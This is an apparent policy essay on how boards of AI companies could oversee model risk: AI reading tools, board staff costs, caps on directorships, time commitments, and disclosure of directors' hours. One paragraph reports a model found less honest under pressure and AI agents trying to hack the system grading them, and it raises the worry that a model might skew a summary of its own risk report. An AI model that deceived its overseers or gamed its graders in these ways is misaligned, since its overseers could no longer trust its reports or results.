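Directors can give a long report to an AI model and ask questions about it. By 2025, several models could take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, and an 80,000-word system card is roughly 110,000 tokens. In minutes, a model can compare that card with the previous one, list the tests that no longer appear and explain unfamiliar terms. This could be the most useful support for a director who has only one free evening.

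AI summaries are less dependable. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models and found them nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain broad generalizations. In a safety paper, changing "we found no sign of this in our tests" to "the model doesn't do this" would be a serious error. *Context Rot*, a 2025 study by the company Chroma, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as their input got longer, even on simple tasks. Today's models are considerably better, so directors can use these results to decide what to check, but not to estimate current error rates.

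Even a low error rate matters in a long report. Suppose a Risk Report contains 40 facts that a director should know, and an AI tool misses each of them 5% of the time. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If the director added a second, equally accurate tool whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's, the chance that at least one fact would be missed by both would be about 10%. AI models are trained on similar data and probably make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller.

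A tool supplied by the company that directors oversee raises further concerns. Managers might see the directors' questions and learn before the meeting what the committee suspects. They would also choose which documents the tool could search. And a director who asks Claude about the risks of Claude is relying on the model under review. Evidence from 2026 supports this last concern. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models. Amodei writes that, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a group of AI agents tried to hack the system that was grading them. Neither case shows that a model would distort a summary of its own Risk Report, but a director could not easily rule this out.

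A competitor's model would avoid part of this problem, but the company would reasonably refuse to send its secrets to a competitor. The board's staff could instead run a model with published weights on computers that management can't access. It might be weaker, but it only needs to catch important omissions. Directors could still use the company's model for ordinary searches, through an account that the board's staff control, and ask it for page numbers and exact quotations that an analyst can check.

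A tool that only reads documents can't find what they leave out. An AI reading the February Risk Report would have missed the gap in Anthropic's filters, just as a director would have. A tool with access to the live systems might have found it, but running that kind of check would be a job for the auditors.

### What a minimal staff might cost

The following illustration is for a company that releases models about as often as Anthropic does. The costs are rough assumptions and include benefits.

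| Role | People | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Head of board staff | 1 | $0.9 million |
| Technical analysts for evaluations, alignment and security | 3 | $2.1 million |
| Internal auditors with engineering experience | 4 | $2 million |
| Secretary for records and alerts | 1 | $0.25 million |
| Outside advisers and independent tests | Hired as needed | $3 million |
| Secure computers and AI tools | None | $0.75 million |
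| Total | 9 | $9 million |

Together, the three analysts would work about 5,400 hours a year, roughly six times what two safety committee members would spend in the demanding year of the earlier time budget. The table omits the chief risk officer because management needs one anyway, and embedded evaluators because they should stay independent of the board as well.

Anthropic could easily afford this staff. Its November share offering was worth about 9,000 times the staff's annual cost. That cost would be less than 5% of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in the Accenture arrangement.

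Recruiting analysts for the board would be harder than paying them. People who can judge an evaluation can usually get a job at an AI developer, where their shares may be worth far more than their salary. Board analysts should not hold those shares, so they would need more cash. If each analyst cost $2 million instead of $700,000, the total would rise to $12.9 million, which is still small for such a company.

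The safety committee should hire and dismiss the analysts, and the board should set their budget for several years so that management can't cut it after a critical memo. To reduce the risk of capture, analysts could serve fixed terms and agree not to work for the company for two years afterward. US law already makes outside auditors wait a year before taking certain senior financial jobs at a company they have audited. A longer ban would better protect the analysts' independence but make them even harder to recruit.

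Anthropic's trustees could share the board's analysts, which would cost little and spare the company from answering two sets of questions. But the trustees also have to judge whether the directors are doing their job, and for that they would need at least one person whom the directors couldn't dismiss.

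## Should rules cap outside posts or require a minimum of time?

No law or listing rule sets how many days directors of an AI company must spend on the role, or limits how many other jobs they may have. The rules that come closest concern committees, published safety frameworks and seats at other listed companies.

### What binds AI companies now

The European Union has the most detailed rules on who inside a developer is responsible for risk. Most leading developers follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

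The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory's safety framework to describe how it allocates responsibility for serious risks. The chapter's eighth commitment gives oversight to a board committee or another independent body. It also calls for the people responsible for risk to have enough staff, money, information and computing power. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, summarizes this as making sure "appropriate resources are available for those in charge". A generous reader could count a director's hours as a resource, but the code doesn't mention them. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year, but they don't have to ask whether the overseers had enough time.

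California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance. Its whistleblower rules also require them to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A developer whose board meets quarterly can comply without adding a meeting.

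New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and also doesn't address directors' time. It places a new AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already vets the people who run the banks it licenses, but the new office has no power to vet those who run AI developers.

Nasdaq requires an audit committee of at least three independent directors, and regular meetings of the independent directors without managers. Both rules apply to Anthropic even though it is a controlled company. Neither sets minimum hours or limits other jobs. Besides its rule on audit committee seats, the New York Stock Exchange makes listed companies publish guidelines on what they expect of directors, including attendance and reading meeting papers in advance, but each company decides what to expect.

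Some large investors and their advisers limit how many boards a director can sit on. ISS and Glass Lewis, the two firms that advise most large investors on how to vote, generally oppose a director who sits on more than five public company boards. For chief executives of public companies, ISS allows two outside boards and Glass Lewis one. BlackRock has usually allowed four boards in total, or two for an executive. State Street has asked the largest companies to publish their own policy on board seats. These limits count only seats at listed companies, so they leave out private companies, nonprofits and most full-time jobs.

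They also have almost no force at Anthropic or OpenAI. Investors bought about $93.5 billion of Anthropic's stock in an offering that closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026), but the trust and the co-founders still decide who sits on the board. OpenAI is considering a stock-market listing in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026), but the OpenAI Foundation would presumably keep its sole right to appoint the company's directors.

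### The bank cap applied to Anthropic and OpenAI

If a regulator treated both companies as significant banks, each director could hold at most one executive and two non-executive directorships, or four non-executive ones, with the usual exemptions.

Anthropic's trustees would probably hold no posts that count toward a cap on directorships. Morley and colleagues say the trustees hold a special class of shares and use it to elect directors, which makes the trust more like a stockholder than a board. Even if a supervisor treated the trust as a board, the shares carry no economic rights, so the trust would have a good claim to the exemption for non-commercial organizations. The nonprofits that Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine run are also exempt, and a professorship like Christopher Stubbs's isn't a directorship.

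The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case because it is a charity that controls one of the world's most valuable companies, and a supervisor might doubt that its aims are predominantly non-commercial. For most of its directors this would make no difference, because they also sit on the board of OpenAI Group and the two seats would count as one. They include the two who joined in July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理* (康, 2026) lists them on both boards.

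The table counts only the posts named in this section and the last mentioned main jobs, so a full declaration could add to it.

| Person | Executive directorships | Non-executive directorships | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | 1 | 0 | Within the cap |
| Vas Narasimhan | 1 | 1 | Within the cap |
| Chris Liddell | 0 | 2 | Within the cap |
| Yasmin Razavi | 0 or 1 | 3 or 4 | Depends on her job at Spark |
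| Anthropic's four trustees | 0 | 0, or 1 if the trust counts | Within the cap |
| Bret Taylor | 1 | 1 | Within the cap |
| David Vélez, Robin Vince | 1 | 1 | Within the cap |
| Adam D'Angelo | 1 | 1 or 2 | Within the cap, possibly at the limit |
| Zico Kolter | 0 | 0 to 2 | Within the cap |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi, early 2025 | 1 | 3 | One too many |

Liddell's second directorship is at Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a fusion power company. Anthropic also lists him as a director of the Council on Foreign Relations, which wouldn't count because it is a nonprofit. D'Angelo would be at the limit if he is still on the board of the software company Asana. Kolter's count depends on the Foundation and on whether he is a director of Gray Swan. Reed Hastings, who isn't in the table, would exceed the cap only if he held four other outside seats, or ran a company and held two.

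Razavi is one of two people for whom the cap might matter. NFX's *Investing Profile* puts her on the boards of Anthropic, the chip designer MatX, the video company Pika and the payroll company Deel. Draftboard's *Yasmin Razavi* lists Deel only as an investment. Neither profile is strong evidence, and NFX's still lists her as a product manager at Snapchat, a job she held before joining Spark Capital. With three or four non-executive seats, she would be within the cap. But if her partnership at Spark counted as an executive directorship, she would have one or two seats too many, and a supervisor can authorize only one extra. The exemption for part-owned companies wouldn't help, because it covers companies in which the bank itself has a stake, and these stakes belong to Spark.

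Ogunlesi's case is clearer, at least based on the posts he held when he joined OpenAI's board in January 2025. He ran Global Infrastructure Partners and sat on the board of its owner, BlackRock, which together would count as one executive directorship. He was also a director of the golf company Topgolf Callaway Brands and the oil company Kosmos Energy. With OpenAI, that made three non-executive seats, so he would have had to get authorization or give one up.

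Neither of them is known to sit on a safety committee. Going by public biographies, the cap would not remove any member of the committees at Anthropic or OpenAI that oversee the risks of new models. It would also not affect the chief executives of Novartis, Nubank and BNY. A full-time job of this kind takes at least 225 days a year. In the earlier time budget, a safety committee member needed 30 days in an ordinary year and about 55 in a demanding one. That would bring Narasimhan of Novartis to 255 or 280 days, and a year has about 260 weekdays. He may well work weekends, but any supervisor who added up his posts would ask about this before asking about a venture capitalist's fourth board seat.

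### A stricter cap

Regulators could fix this by counting full-time jobs, for example by barring anyone who runs another organization from an AI company's safety committee. That rule would remove Narasimhan, one of the two members of Anthropic's committee, and D'Angelo at OpenAI. If it also covered trustees, Anthropic would lose Shah and Fontaine, two of its four.

The obvious objection to either rule is that too few people could replace the directors it would disqualify. Candidates must understand the technology or a related field, have no financial stake, and be willing to contradict famous executives. US antitrust law already generally bars people from serving as directors of two competing companies. Some of the same people have held oversight roles at more than one AI company. Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee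 in September 2026, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*.

The outside job may also be the reason a person is useful. Anthropic credits Narasimhan with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, and Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. If a rule allowed such people to join only after they retired, boards would get their experience later, when it was somewhat out of date.

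But there are also few seats to fill. Three committee members at each of six developers makes eighteen people, and the rule could let every other director keep a full-time job. Finding eighteen retired executives, scientists and officials with the right background seems difficult but possible, especially if the companies maintain current pay. A transition of two or three years would avoid emptying the committees at once.

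A bigger weakness of a cap is that people could evade it. A busy person could become an adviser or a board observer instead of a director. Kolter already attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer, for good reasons, and a cap would not count that work. A chief executive could also become an equally busy executive chair. A rule that defined jobs by the days they take would catch more of these cases, but it would no longer be a simple cap, and someone would have to judge how many days each job takes.

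### A minimum number of days

A regulator could instead follow Sir David Walker's approach and have each letter of appointment specify a minimum time commitment, perhaps 30 days a year for outside directors and 50 for members of the safety committee. This would cost almost nothing and would give the board's chair a stated requirement to cite when a director stops preparing. It would probably also discourage a few candidates who think of the post as an honor.

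A minimum of time would be very easy to evade, because a director can sign a letter that says 50 days and work 20. Euro-area banks have the same problem, though their supervisor can at least compare figures across banks. The best argument for a minimum is that it is useful as a promise even if outsiders can't check it. The other directors will notice whether a colleague keeps it, and they can decline to renominate someone who doesn't.

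An annual number of days also doesn't guarantee that a director is free when the work arrives. A better clause would require safety committee members to be able to clear a working week at two weeks' notice, four or five times a year. The chief executive of a large company would find that much harder to promise honestly than 50 days a year, so asking for it would help show whether a director is available enough. The company would also have to commit to sending nearly final results two weeks ahead, since otherwise the clause would only shift blame to the directors.

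Any minimum could become the norm. If the law requires 30 days, a director who needs 45 may find it harder to persuade the others to add meetings.

### A supervisor's time test

The comparison with banks works well for the directors themselves. Non-executive directors of banks and AI companies both judge a complicated business from management's papers, and a mistake may harm people who own no shares. In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic acknowledged that its legal form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". A director who runs another organization also has just as little time to read about an AI model as about a bank's loan book.

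The comparison with banks fails on supervision. A bank needs a license to operate, but an AI developer doesn't need one to train a model. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information, evaluate models and fine companies, but it has no say in who sits on their boards. California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking SB 53, which sets no standard for directors.

Peer data would be almost as hard to obtain. The ECB can compare thousands of declarations, but the six leading US developers have perhaps 60 directors among them, and SpaceX's directors also oversee its rocket business. If a candidate for Anthropic's safety committee declared 25 days, a supervisor could compare that figure with those of only a handful of similar directors, most of them at OpenAI. The supervisor could instead estimate how long the work takes by counting releases, pages and meetings, but nobody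 has tested such an estimate against what good directors do.

Officials with the power to reject directors for lack of time could also use it as a political pretext for rejecting inconvenient ones, since governments want a great deal from AI companies. Bank supervisors have the same power, but the ECB is independent by treaty and has written criteria. An AI office under a president or governor would be more exposed to pressure. Publishing the reasons for rejections and giving a right of appeal would reduce this risk but not remove it.

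A time test could probably start in New York, because the state's Department of Financial Services already employs people who assess bankers. The legislature would have to give the AI office new powers, and one state would decide who may govern companies that operate everywhere. A more modest version would let the office request each overseer's full list of posts and comment on it, without giving the office a veto.

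A company could also check for itself whether its directors have enough time. The nominating committee is the obvious choice, but at Anthropic that would mean Daniela Amodei judging whether other directors have enough time to oversee her. The trust could do it better by reviewing its appointees' commitments every year, though nobody outside the trust would review the trustees' own commitments.

### A full-time chair

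A rule requiring a full-time board chair would change nothing at Anthropic, because its chair, Daniela Amodei, already works there full-time. To make a difference, the rule would have to require a chair who is independent of management. For AI oversight, the chair of the safety committee matters more than the chair of the board.

A full-time safety committee chair would have about 225 days a year, four times what the committee member in the demanding year needed. The chair could use that time to follow internal models before release decisions, sit in on researchers' arguments, and supervise the board's own analysts. None of the other options would give directors a comparable presence during training and internal use, when part-time oversight is weakest. The extra salary might be $1 million a year, which these companies could easily afford.

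A chair who works in the building every day will lose some independence, because they will make friends there and share the staff's worries about competitors. Nasdaq's definition of independence doesn't count board and committee fees among the payments that disqualify a director, so the chair could get all their income from the company and still formally qualify as independent.

A single term of five or six years, with pay fixed at the start, would remove most of the reason to please management. The trust or the Foundation should choose the person, and only it should be able to dismiss them. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no equivalent body, and a founder who controls the votes could pick someone agreeable. A ban on taking a job at the company afterward would also help, and would have ruled out a move like Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's from the trust to management.

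Companies could evade the rule by appointing a recently retired executive, or by allowing the chair so many outside activities that the job is full-time only on paper. Both are fairly easy to forbid and to spot. Social independence is harder to protect, and the best safeguard is probably for the other committee members to stay part-time and keep their own sources of income.

### Compulsory pay

Making pay compulsory would change the least, because listed companies already pay their outside directors well and Anthropic reportedly pays its trustees. A pay requirement would matter mainly at a nonprofit parent whose directors are unpaid, as OpenAI's once were, where it might allow someone without private wealth to serve.

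Paying overseers by the day would be a mistake because it rewards long hours, which nobody can check. A flat fee with a deduction for missed meetings is simpler, and even small sums may improve attendance. Lawmakers who worry about independence could require the company to pay the fee in cash and forbid it to change the amount during a term. A larger fee would mostly give an overseer more to lose.

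### Published attendance and hours

The US rule on naming directors with poor attendance does not distinguish a director who attends 76% of meetings from one who attends all of them. Listed companies must also disclose directors' seats at other public companies but not at private ones, so an outsider has to work out Razavi's commitments from two profiles that disagree.

A better disclosure would fit on one page. For each director and trustee, it would list every outside post and the estimated days it takes, attendance at each committee, and hours worked for the company. For the safety committee, it would add how many major releases the members reviewed and how many days before each release they received the results. The corporate secretary already has most of this. The number of days would be especially valuable because it shows whether management gave the directors a fair chance to review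 the results, and the company can take it from its own records rather than anyone's memory.

Directors would still estimate their own hours, and some would exaggerate. Many boards distribute papers through software that records who opened which document and for how long. An internal auditor could compare those logs with the declared hours, which would catch a director who claimed 50 days but never opened a system card. A determined director could still inflate the logged time by leaving files open, and many directors would find the check insulting.

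Lawyers would raise the more serious problem that, after a disaster, stockholders would search the published hours for proof that the directors had neglected their duty. Directors who expect this will round up their hours or schedule meetings mainly to raise the total. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by making clear that low hours alone don't prove bad faith, which is roughly the view Delaware's courts would take anyway.

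Publication would not need a new supervisor. The EU's Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) already requires signatories to send their framework to the AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of confirming it, and the EU could add the page to that framework. California could add it to the framework that SB 53 makes developers publish. Anthropic and OpenAI could also publish the page voluntarily, and the OpenAI Foundation already has to report its directors' average weekly hours.
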